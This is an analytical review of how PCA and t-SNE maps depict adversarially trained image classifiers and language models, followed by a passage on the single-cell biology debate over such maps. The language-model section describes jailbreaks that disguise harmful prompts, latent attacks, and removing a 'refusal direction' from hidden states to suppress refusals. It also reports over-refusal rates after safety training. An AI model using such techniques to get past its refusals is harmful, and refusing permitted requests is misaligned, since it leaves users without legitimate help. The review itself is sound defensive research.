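Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, counted how many principal components a network needs to classify accurately, because a component can hold a lot of variance without helping classification. They ran PCA on the latent vectors of clean images, kept only the first K components of each vector, and passed the result to the network's final layer. They then increased K until the network regained 99% of its normal clean accuracy.

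For robust accuracy, they projected the attacked images' vectors onto the same components and looked for the K that gave the best result. They tested WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Components for 99% of clean accuracy | Components at the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With feature alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
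| With both | 15 | 23 |

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Feature alignment adds a loss term that makes the classifier's latent vectors resemble the generator's internal ones.

Huang and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network needs only 14 components for nearly all its clean accuracy, while it took 143 to capture 95% of the variance in Ramesh and colleagues' network. The networks and training settings differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but most of the extra components in an adversarially trained network seem to contribute little to its answers on clean images. Huang and colleagues don't give a figure for a standard network, so we can't tell from their results whether adversarial training also raises the number of components needed for clean accuracy.

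Robust accuracy was highest with 9 components, the number that ten collapsed classes would span, and fell as more were added. Huang and colleagues suggest that attacks may rely disproportionately on the less important components. This would support the earlier worry that PCA before t-SNE could remove much of an attack's effect from a joint map. But the researchers seem to have made the attacks against the full network. An attacker who knew that only 9 components remained could target those, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness.

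The counts also don't track robustness. Synthetic images and feature alignment both improved robust accuracy in the paper's main tests, but synthetic images lowered the first count from 14 to 11 and alignment raised it to 42. A robust network can evidently concentrate its class information in few dimensions or spread it over many.

Theory doesn't require many dimensions either. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, prove that the average loss under attack is at most

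clean loss + λΛε

where ε is the budget, Λ is the most by which the network can amplify a change to its input, and λ is the corresponding limit for the loss function. The number of dimensions that the features occupy doesn't appear in this bound.

### Other estimates of dimension

Other studies don't clearly support the increase from 12 to 143. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same 95% count, but at many layers. They trained ResNets with an extra loss term that raised or lowered class selectivity, which is high when individual units respond mainly to one class. The more selective networks resisted FGSM and PGD better, and their early layers had fewer dimensions. A non-linear estimate of dimension and other variance cut-offs gave similar results.

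These networks had no adversarial training, but Leavitt and Morcos found that PGD training also makes units more selective. They cite earlier work in which adversarial training reduced the rank of a network's representations, meaning the number of independent directions in them. Ramesh and colleagues found the opposite.

Both could be right if the effect differs between layers. Neural collapse is strongest near the end of a network, so a standard network's features may occupy unusually few dimensions there and many more in the early layers. Adversarial training could then lower the number of dimensions in the early layers and raise it in the last ones. Plotting that number at every layer would test this, if the standard and adversarially trained networks shared the same design and training schedule.

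Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly the latent vectors spread over a sphere after scaling each to length 1. Adversarial training made the spread less even, which they interpret as a loss of feature diversity. This is compatible with a higher component count, because vectors that all point in roughly the same direction are unevenly spread but can still differ slightly along many dimensions. The component count measures only those differences, since PCA subtracts the average vector first.

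### How to tell the explanations apart

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a blurred map by classifying the same new images in three ways: with a linear probe on the 512 features, by their nearest neighbours in the original space, and by their nearest neighbours on the map.

| Main cause of the blur | Linear probe | Neighbours in the original space | Neighbours on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
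| The classes overlap | Many errors | Many errors | Many errors |
| Variation within classes swamps the gaps | Few errors | Many errors | Many errors |
| Two dimensions are too few | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |

Mao and colleagues' results partly answer the question for attacked images. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attacked image's nearest neighbours in the original space gave the right label about as often as the network did. This is evidence against the possibility in the middle row, but the same comparison on clean images would be more relevant to Ramesh and colleagues' maps.

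Shared features can contribute to any of these patterns, so they need a separate test. If they matter, the mixing should mostly involve related classes, such as cars with trucks or cats with dogs, and the averages of those classes should be closer together in the original feature space than the averages of unrelated classes. Neural collapse is easy to measure by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between them, which gives zero in a fully collapsed network.

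Another test is to keep only the first 14 principal components of the vectors and map them again. If low-variance directions cause the blur, the new map should be sharper, provided the classifier is still nearly as accurate using only those components. If the classes stay mixed in both the new map and the nearest-neighbour lists for the 14 components, the discarded directions weren't the main cause.

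## Language models before and after adversarial training

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*, which plays the same role as an image's latent vector. Researchers usually map the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, because it can contain information from the whole prompt and the model uses it to choose the first token of its answer.

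Most of these maps compare harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones, such as a request for health tips. Some add *pseudo-harmful* prompts, which look dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusing these is called *over-refusal*.

For language models, the adversarial examples are *jailbreaks*, harmful prompts that an attacker has disguised so that the model answers them. Unlike adversarial images, jailbreaks are usually not limited to small changes. The disguised prompt may be many times longer than the original and in a different style, so its position on a map can change for many reasons.

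### Changing hidden states instead of text

Text doesn't allow the small, gradient-guided adjustments that an attacker can make to pixels, because a token is either one word or another, and searching through possible tokens is slow. *Latent adversarial training* changes the hidden states instead. If h is the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g is the rest, the training problem becomes

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

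Here x is the prompt, y is the answer the model should give (a refusal, if x is harmful), and δ is a change to the hidden states within the limits S. This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the change moved from the input to the middle of the network. Because the changed hidden states needn't match any real text, the training may protect against attacks that nobody has written yet, but it may also waste computation on states that no prompt could produce.

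LATPC, a method from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, replaces the search for the worst δ with a fixed recipe. It pairs 128 harmful prompts with 128 harmless ones, subtracts the harmless hidden state from the harmful one in each pair, and averages the differences to get a vector D. This is a rough estimate of what the model adds to a hidden state when it recognises a harmful request. LATPC keeps only the 30% of dimensions in which the difference varies least between pairs, and subtracts part of D from each harmful prompt's hidden state:

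h′ = h − 0.6 (M ⊙ D)

M is 1 in the dimensions LATPC keeps and 0 in the others. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. If D is (5, 2, −1) and only the first dimension is stable enough to keep, a hidden state of (4, 1, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0). The model then learns to refuse the harmful prompt even when this signal is weaker.

Because this training causes over-refusal, LATPC adds a *calibration* step when the model is in use. A linear classifier at each layer estimates the probability that a prompt is pseudo-harmful rather than harmless. If the probability is above a threshold close to zero, LATPC moves the hidden state towards the harmless side, just far enough to reach the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 1% and the classifier's weight vector has length 2. A classifier score of 2 means a probability of 88%, and a score of −4.6 means 1%, so LATPC moves the hidden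 state by (2 + 4.6) / 2 = 3.3.

### LATPC's maps and its measurements

Yi and colleagues made their maps with PCA, in the main text and the appendix, so the maps don't have the distortions that t-SNE's perplexity setting can cause. But two principal components can still miss a difference between groups.

One set of maps shows every layer of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, before and after adversarial training. In the early layers, harmful and harmless prompts are mixed. In the deeper layers of the original model, they are partly separate, and pseudo-harmful prompts sit with the harmless ones. After training, the pseudo-harmful prompts sit between the other two groups. Yi and colleagues say this shift explains the rise in over-refusal, because the model now mistakes these prompts for harmful ones.

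Another set of maps shows layer 28 with prompts from five jailbreak attacks. In the original model, the disguised prompts tend to move towards the harmless ones, and prompts from the most successful attack overlap most with the harmless ones. After training, the disguised prompts are easier to tell apart from harmless prompts.

The measurements for Llama3-8B concern three states of the model:

| State of the model | Over-refusal | Success of the strongest attack |
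|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 91.8% |
| After adversarial training | 52.3% | 67.9% |
| After training, with calibration | 26.2% or 36.2% | 13.8% |

The over-refusal rate with calibration is 26.2% in the table of main results but 36.2% in the table that compares the model with and without calibration. The text describes a drop of 16.1 percentage points, which fits 36.2%. Both rates are possible on a test of 130 prompts, where they correspond to 34 and 47 refusals. A rate of 26.2% would be the lowest of the four latent adversarial training methods that Yi and colleagues tested, but 36.2% would be higher than the 29.2% of a method called ReFAT.

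The rise from 10.0% to 52.3% is consistent with the map, but it doesn't show that the shift caused the refusals, since the same training produced both. A simple check would be to see whether the prompts that moved furthest are the ones the model refuses.

The calibration step is better evidence because over-refusal fell when it moved hidden states back towards the harmless side. Over-refusal also fell in the other two models tested, from 83.1% to 45.0% in Mistral-7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% in Gemma-7B. In Llama3-8B, however, calibration undid only 16.1 of the 42.3 percentage points that training added, or 26.1 if the lower figure is right. The direction that separates pseudo-harmful from harmless prompts therefore seems to explain some but not all of the over-refusal. Yi and colleagues also took the classifiers' pseudo-harmful training prompts from the same benchmark as the 130 test prompts.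 Any overlap between the two sets would make calibration look better than it is.

The linear classifiers separate pseudo-harmful from harmless prompts with nearly 90% accuracy in all four models that Yi and colleagues tested, yet these two groups sit together in the map of the original Llama3-8B. Yi and colleagues don't state whether they trained the classifiers before or after adversarial training, but after is more likely because LATPC uses the classifiers on the trained model. In that case the accuracy agrees with the map, which shows the pseudo-harmful prompts moving away from the harmless ones after adversarial training. If they trained the classifiers before, the groups were already separate in directions that the map left out.

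In either case, 90% accuracy doesn't show that the model treats the pseudo-harmful prompts as dangerous. Those prompts contain words like "kill" much more often than ordinary requests, so a classifier could separate the groups by vocabulary alone.

Adversarial training makes disguised prompts easier to tell apart from harmless ones on the maps, but the strongest attack still succeeds in 67.9% of its attempts against the trained model without calibration.

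Calibration appears to reduce this to 13.8%, but an appendix table comparing ways of judging the answers gives 30.8% for what seems to be the same test. The four other judging methods give between 26.4% and 32.1%, so 13.8% may be too low. On another set of harmful requests, the same attack succeeded 63.0% of the time against the calibrated model and 76.0% against the original.

The effect of calibration on attacks is also hard to explain from the maps. If harmful prompts succeed because their hidden states resemble harmless ones, moving hidden states towards the harmless side should help the attacker. Doing so raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4% in Mistral-7B but lowered it in Llama3-8B. Yi and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B is less well aligned and more sensitive to changes in its hidden states, but the position of hidden states along a single line from harmless to harmful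 can't account for both results.

Overlap on the map also doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Two of the five attacks succeeded only 5.2% and 6.3% of the time against the original Llama3-8B, barely above the 4.4% for undisguised harmful prompts. If the prompts from these two attacks also moved towards the harmless group, as the description of the maps implies, then part of the movement probably came from the disguise and had little to do with whether the model would answer.

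### Adversarial training with images and text

LLaVA-1.5 is a model that answers questions about images. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, trained it to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has altered the image. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO compares the model with a fixed reference model and minimises

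−log σ(β (A_p − A_r))

A_p is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, and A_r is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference. If training doubles the probability of a preferred refusal and halves that of a rejected harmful answer, A_p − A_r is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39, and the loss falls.

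Weng and colleagues first trained the reference model adversarially, using PGD to find the image changes that made the harmful answer most likely. They then altered the images shown to the model during DPO.

Weng and colleagues use PCA to plot the model's last hidden state. Their plots include a harmful and a harmless group of reference prompts, similar in format and length. In the original model, harmful requests from a standard benchmark sit near the harmful group, but attacks move them towards the harmless one. After adversarial training, the attacked requests stay closer to the harmful group. Weng and colleagues take this to mean that the trained model recognises harmful requests even under attack.

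| Training | Attacked requests on the map | Success with a new image for each request | Success with one image for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near the harmless group | 84.0% | 64.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No clear return to the harmful group | 76.0% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | Not on the map | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Only the DPO step is adversarial | Nearer the harmful group | 8.5% | 7.5% |
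| Only the reference model is adversarial | Nearer the harmful group | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Both | Nearer the harmful group | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The maps broadly agree with these results, since the three models in which the attacked requests move back are also the most robust. But a model can become much safer without this movement, because supervised fine-tuning cut the success of the second attack from 64.5% to 19.0% and didn't produce the same shift. The maps also leave out ordinary DPO, which greatly improved robustness, so readers can't tell whether the movement comes from the adversarial part of the training or from DPO in general.

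The maps also don't show how much worse the training makes the model at ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of ordinary conversation and reasoning about images, the score fell from 59.5 to 54.4 with ordinary DPO and to 48.2 with both changes. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model may have become too cautious. Adding pseudo-harmful requests to the map, as Yi and colleagues did, could help test this.

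Weng and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training, changing the hidden states at four layers instead of the pixels. When both training steps were adversarial, the result was similar to that of changing pixels, and the first attack succeeded 2.0% of the time. When only the DPO step was adversarial, the attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for changes to pixels. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to patterns in the latent changes that real attacks don't produce.

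### A blurred map and a stronger refusal signal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the standard version, one trained on changes to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and one trained on changes to the hidden states at layer 4 (latent adversarial training). The paper's PCA plots suggest that latent adversarial training made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart.

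Yi and colleagues report the opposite for Llama3-8B, and say that harmful and harmless prompts merely stayed apart in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The studies used different models, and LATPC removes a particular signal instead of searching for the worst change. Abbas and colleagues plotted layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, while Yi and colleagues plotted disguised prompts at layer 28. Latent adversarial training may not change such maps in a consistent way.

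Abbas and colleagues then measured how the model represents refusal. They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, took the difference between the hidden states in each pair, and applied *singular value decomposition* (SVD) to the 100 differences. SVD works like PCA but doesn't subtract the average first, so it ranks directions by how much of the total squared length they capture.

Subtracting the average can change the result a lot. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a total squared length of 20, of which SVD assigns 18, or 90%, to the first axis. PCA first subtracts their average, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so all the remaining variance lies on the second axis. SVD can therefore pick up what harmful prompts have in common, while PCA shows only how the pairs differ from one another.

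| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | First component | Second component | Refusals after removing its own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained on embedding changes | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Trained on hidden-state changes | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Two components capture about 74% of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the standard model. The differences had become more concentrated, even though the PCA plots seemed to show the two groups moving closer together. These results can both be true because PCA on all the prompts captures whatever varies most, including topic and wording, and the first two components may not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

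The last column shows the result of an attack on the model's internals. Abbas and colleagues averaged the differences at layer 14 to get a *refusal direction*, removed it from all the hidden states, and counted how often the model still refused 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model resisted the attack best. The latent-trained model refused slightly less often than the standard one, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was the most effective against all three models.

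Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training gives the model a more precise representation of refusal, which an attacker with access to its internals can then exploit. The link between a concentrated representation and vulnerability is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three versions of one model. They acknowledge they don't know exactly what their directions mean. The paired prompts were about different subjects, so part of the second component may reflect something other than refusal.

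### Disguised prompts under a linear probe

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of whether PCA misses a difference between disguised prompts, in *Align in Depth*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as benign ones, keeping as much of the wording and sentence structure as possible, and checked the results with a safety classifier. They then applied the same disguise to the harmful and benign versions, so the disguise can't explain any difference between the two groups' hidden states.

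Zhang and colleagues applied PCA and a linear probe to the hidden state of the last prompt token at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probe separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly when they were not disguised. When they were disguised, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable on the PCA plot, but the probe still classified about 80% of the prompts correctly, so the plot hid a difference between the groups.

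The 80% accuracy may understate the true separation. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on 10% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Their harmful requests came from a set of 520, so each probe had at most about 50 harmful examples and a similar number of benign ones, while each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. With so few examples, the probe may not have found the best boundary. The small sample can't explain the whole drop, though, because a probe trained on the same share of undisguised prompts made about a tenth as many mistakes.

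The information is evidently present in the hidden state, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. The harmful requests in this test were disguised well enough that the model answered them, even though a simple classifier could recognise most of them. A probe therefore doesn't measure the same thing as an attack test, and a good probe result doesn't guarantee safety.

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on every token of the model's answers, not just on the last prompt token. In the original model, harmful and benign answers became harder to tell apart as the harmful answer continued. They then fine-tuned the model to steer its hidden states away from harmful answers, including those it had already begun. After this training, the probes separated the later tokens better, and the success rate of one type of disguise fell from 89.8% to 0%.

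This wasn't adversarial training, and the training loss rewarded the model for separating the hidden states, which partly explains the better probe results. The comparison is still useful because both models processed the same conversations, all generated by the original model, so differences in the text can't explain the change. Maps that compare each model on its own jailbreaks don't have this advantage.

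### Length, templates and the choice of benign prompts

Zhang and colleagues' rewritten requests address the most serious problem with these maps. Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, which may differ in length, topic and style. A map can then separate the collections even if the model's features don't encode which requests are dangerous. Weng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing reference prompts of similar length and format, but their attacked requests still differ from both groups because they include an image designed to mislead the model.

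A researcher can check for this by training a classifier on prompt length or word counts alone. If this classifier separates the groups as well as a probe on the hidden states, the probe hasn't shown that the model represents harmfulness. Disguising harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones would show how much of the movement on a map comes from the disguise.

Chat models usually receive each prompt in a fixed template, so the last token can be the same formatting marker for every prompt. Without the template, one prompt may end in a question mark and another in a noun, and that alone will make their last-token hidden states differ. Two studies of the same model can therefore get different maps if only one used the template.

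*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left the template out of its maps of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also plotted a different quantity, the change that layer 12 makes to the hidden state, averaged over the first eight steps of the answer. Each t-SNE map shows prompts from seven types of jailbreak and one of four sets of benign prompts: harmless instructions, school maths problems, general requests, or a mixture.

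All four maps used the same t-SNE settings, but the layout varied with the set of benign prompts. Some types of jailbreak formed distinct groups, while others overlapped with one another or with benign prompts. Dang and colleagues call these maps "qualitative visualizations rather than quantitative evidence of separability" in the original space. They use the maps only as a reason to try a defence that adapts to each prompt, and they judge the defence by how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses benign requests.

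The choice of benign prompts can also make a numerical measure look better than it should. To choose a layer for their defence, Dang and colleagues measured how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and tested how well this number separates harmful prompts from benign ones. At the best layers, it separated them almost perfectly. But the benign prompts were all maths problems, which differ from harmful requests in many ways besides being safe. Pseudo-harmful prompts would be a harder and more relevant comparison.

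### Small groups and the choice of layer

Maps of language models often contain only a few hundred prompts, while image researchers can easily map thousands of test images. With so few points, t-SNE's perplexity setting matters more, especially for a small group of pseudo-harmful prompts.

Suppose a map has 200 harmful and harmless prompts and 10 pseudo-harmful ones that lie close together, far from the rest. At a perplexity of 30, Barnes-Hut t-SNE keeps 90 neighbours for each point. Only 9 of a pseudo-harmful prompt's neighbours can be pseudo-harmful, so the other 81 must come from the other groups. If the 9 are all equally close and the 81 all equally far away, the outside neighbours get about 28% of the prompt's affinity. Their share falls to about 10% with 20 pseudo-harmful prompts and about 0.5% with 30.

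These shares don't depend on how far away the other groups are. If the outside neighbours include both harmful and harmless prompts, t-SNE may place the small group between them. Having too few pseudo-harmful prompts could therefore be enough to put them in the middle of a t-SNE map, which is where Yi and colleagues' PCA maps show them after training. Adding more prompts or lowering the perplexity would show whether this had happened.

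Researchers can also pick a favourable map by choosing which layer to plot. Yi and colleagues found harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in deeper layers, and Zhang and colleagues found disguised prompts harder to distinguish in early layers. Dang and colleagues' attention measure worked best in the early to middle layers, and the best layer differed across the nine models they examined. A map of a single layer can therefore make adversarial training look more or less effective than it was, particularly if the researcher chose the layer after seeing the maps.

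Abbas and colleagues' experiments suggest a better way to choose which layer to map. They removed the refusal direction at one layer after another and found that removing it at layer 14 affected refusals most in all three versions of their model. Their published plots don't include that layer, but a map of it would at least show hidden states known to affect the model's answers.

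## The dispute over two-dimensional maps in cell biology

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. The measurements for each cell form a long list of numbers, much like a latent vector. Researchers usually reduce these lists to a few dozen principal components and then draw a t-SNE or UMAP map, which they use to identify cell types, compare experiments and trace how cells develop.

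In 2021, the computational biologist Lior Pachter wrote online that "it's time to stop making t-SNE & UMAP plots". Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that these maps distort the data too much to be useful even for exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defended the maps in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. Much of the disagreement is about how to score a map.

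### Distances, neighbours and labels

One score, the *distance correlation*, is the correlation across all pairs of points between their distance in the original space and their distance on the map. Another, the *share of neighbours kept*, is the fraction of a point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all points. *Label accuracy* is how often a point's nearest neighbours on the map correctly predict its known label.

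These scores can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose eight cells of four types lie in a plane, and two methods each place them on a line:

| Cell | Type | Original position | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | (1, 5) | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | B | (3, 5) | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | C | (20, 0) | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | C | (22, 0) | 22 | 11 |
| 7 | D | (21, 5) | 21 | 30 |
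| 8 | D | (23, 5) | 23 | 31 |

Map 1 keeps only the horizontal coordinate, which is almost exactly what PCA would do. Map 2 keeps each pair together but puts the pairs in an arbitrary order, as t-SNE might. With one neighbour per cell, the scores are:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Neighbours kept | 0% | 100% |
| Label accuracy | 0% | 100% |

A map can also predict a cell's label correctly without keeping any of its nearest neighbours. If each type had 100 cells, a map could replace a cell's ten nearest neighbours with ten others of the same type, and the predicted label would still be correct.

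### The case against the maps

Chari and Pachter tested maps of mouse embryos, mouse brain cells and cultured stem cells, among others. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original gene measurements, using the *Jaccard distance*, which is one minus the fraction of all the listed cells that appear on both lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 that share 14 cells contain 46 different cells, so their distance is 1 − 14/46, or about 0.7. The maps therefore typically lost more than half of each cell's neighbours.

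Some of this loss happened before t-SNE or UMAP ran, because reducing the data to 50 principal components also lost many neighbours, especially in large datasets. But when Chari and Pachter compared the maps with the principal components instead, the average was still above 0.8, which corresponds to about 10 shared neighbours out of 30.

The map also poorly preserved the relations between cell types. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by average distance. The rankings on the map had a correlation of 0.4 or less with the rankings in the original space.

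To test whether the maps preserve distances, they looked for groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far from one another. One embryo dataset contained over 2.5 million such groups, some tightly packed and others widely spread. On the UMAP map, both kinds looked equally spread out.

Chari and Pachter also cite the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about preserving distances in fewer dimensions, to argue that keeping every distance among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the lemma, which gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. Other work shows that some datasets need a number of the same order, but a particular dataset may need far fewer. For example, cells described by 50 principal components fit into 50 dimensions with no distortion. Two dimensions are still too few for most data, even when far fewer than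 1,842 would be enough.

Chari and Pachter's tests of mixing are the most relevant to joint maps of clean and adversarial inputs. Biologists often merge data on cells from two experiments and use a map to check whether the cells have mixed. Chari and Pachter merged data from embryos grown inside and outside the womb, then measured what share of each cell's neighbours came from the same group. When the merged data were scaled one way, the groups were well mixed in the original space but looked more separate on the map. With another scaling, some cells had no neighbours from the other group in the original space, yet the map showed the two groups thoroughly mixed.

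They also compared two merging methods, MNN and Scanorama, on pancreas cells. Both mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but on the UMAP maps MNN seemed to have worked and Scanorama seemed to have failed. A researcher who ranked two adversarial training methods by how well clean and attacked images mixed on their maps could make the same mistake.

Chari and Pachter also predicted the labels of 30% of the cells in several datasets from each cell's 50 nearest neighbours. Accuracy was consistently lower on the maps than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. In one dataset, the labels were 96 drug combinations. The researchers had recorded these with barcodes, so the labels didn't depend on gene activity.

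They recommend measuring mixing directly in the original space, using heat maps of gene activity to show what distinguishes the clusters, and using tree diagrams to show how the clusters relate. They consider a two-dimensional map at best a cartoon to draw after the analysis.

### The elephant

Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses their neural network Picasso, which arranges cells into any chosen outline while trying to preserve the distances between them. They used it to make maps in the shape of an elephant.

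They scored the elephant, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on three datasets. One score correlates the distances between cell types on the map with those in the original space, and the other does the same for the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on both scores, and it did better on the spread within types in all three datasets. Chari and Pachter conclude that the layouts of t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary.

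Lause and colleagues reproduced these scores but argue that both measure only distances. Different cell types overlap heavily on the elephant and the PCA map, while t-SNE and UMAP separate them. Neither score reflects this difference. Biologists often want to find groups of similar cells, so Lause and colleagues added four other measures.

On all three datasets, label accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%. t-SNE and UMAP also scored more than 0.3 higher on silhouette score and more than 0.25 higher on adjusted mutual information, which measures how well an automatic clustering of the map recovers the known cell types.

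This convincingly answers the claim that t-SNE is as arbitrary as Picasso's elephant-shaped map. The elephant is still a good reason to be cautious about a map's overall shape and the positions of its groups, because Picasso could force the data into an absurd outline without lowering either of the original scores.

The reply does not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, including the tests of mixing. The two papers largely agree about neighbours. Every method that Lause and colleagues tested kept fewer than 40% of the ten nearest neighbours. They argue that label accuracy stays high because the replacements are usually close by in the original space and have the same type.

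The papers disagree more about labels. Lause and colleagues found that label accuracy on t-SNE and UMAP maps was similar to or higher than in the original space, while Chari and Pachter found that it was lower. Both findings could be right, because the teams used partly different datasets and labels, and one team used 10 neighbours while the other used 50.

The source of the labels also matters, because biologists often define cell types by clustering the cells, and common software gives the same list of neighbours to the clustering method and the mapping method. Chari and Pachter point out that a map's agreement with such clusters is not independent evidence for them. Lause and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their three datasets came from clustering, so they also simulated cells with known types and got the same ranking of methods. But they simulated only distinct types, so this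 test doesn't show whether a map would wrongly divide cells that vary continuously.

Maps of neural networks have this problem if their colours show the network's predicted class, because the network computes that prediction from the same latent vectors that the map plots. They avoid it if the colours show each image's true class or whether the image was attacked.

Lause and colleagues also report that silhouette scores were much higher on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original space. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types and that preserving them may be undesirable. That is reasonable for finding cell types, but the higher scores exaggerate how far apart the classes are in the original space, as Bergam and colleagues' impostor of a blood-cell dataset shows.

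### Scores for four kinds of map

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, scored six mapping methods on four datasets. Their 21 authors include Kobak and Leland McInnes, who introduced UMAP, so the review comes largely from people who develop such methods.

These are the scores of four methods on two of the datasets. One has 23,822 mouse brain cells, and the other has 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model.

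| | PCA | Multidimensional scaling | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cells: distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Brain cells: variation in distance ratios | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Brain cells: ten nearest neighbours kept | 2% | 4% | 46% | 25% |
| Wikipedia: distance correlation | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia: variation in distance ratios | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
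| Wikipedia: ten nearest neighbours kept | 0% | 0% | 26% | 8% |

Multidimensional scaling is designed to match the original distances. *σ-distortion* measures how much the ratio of map distance to original distance varies across pairs of points, so lower is better.

PCA does better than t-SNE on both datasets when judged by distance correlation, but worse when judged by σ-distortion. This can happen because correlation ignores a constant difference between the original distances and those on the map. If three original distances are 10, 12 and 14 and the map shows them as 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the ratios of map distance to original distance range from 0.1 to 0.36. People who agree to judge maps by distances can therefore still disagree about which map is best.

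The Wikipedia results are probably the better guide to maps of neural networks. The t-SNE map of nearly half a million paragraphs kept 26% of the ten nearest neighbours. That is far better than chance, but about seven of the ten neighbours around a typical point are wrong. Even so, the map showed clusters with recognisable topics, such as individual countries.

De Bodt and colleagues defend maps as a way to notice things nobody thought to look for. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". In their own work, they have used maps to find clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples and incorrect labels. They add that clustering gets less criticism than mapping, although it also depends on subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more by forcing every point into a group.

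Their advice is still close to the critics'. They tell researchers not to run further calculations on two-dimensional positions and to use other methods to test anything a map suggests. If a map is central to a paper, they recommend reporting a score such as the share of neighbours the map keeps.

They also report that on t-SNE and UMAP maps of human genomes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. The same distortion could put an adversarial example well inside one class's cluster when its latent vector is halfway between two classes.

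### Limits on any flat map

Two-dimensional maps cannot show some neighbour relations correctly, whatever the algorithm. Suppose one point is a neighbour of all the others, but no two of the others are neighbours. A correct map would have to place the others less than some distance r from the central point and at least r from each other, which is possible for at most five points. A point at the mean of a high-dimensional cloud has nearly this relation to the others, so adding one can ruin a map.

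Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study how many dimensions such relations need in general. They start from a *graph*, a list of which pairs of points are neighbours. A map preserves the graph at level α if there is a distance r such that

- all neighbours are less than r apart, and
- all other pairs are at least αr apart.

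At α = 1, a reader could recover every neighbour relation by measuring distances on the map. At lower values, the distances between neighbours can overlap with those between non-neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues prove that for nearly all graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to log n. It grows almost as fast if every point has the same small number of neighbours. Clear clusters usually don't help, because the map still has to fit the relations inside each one.

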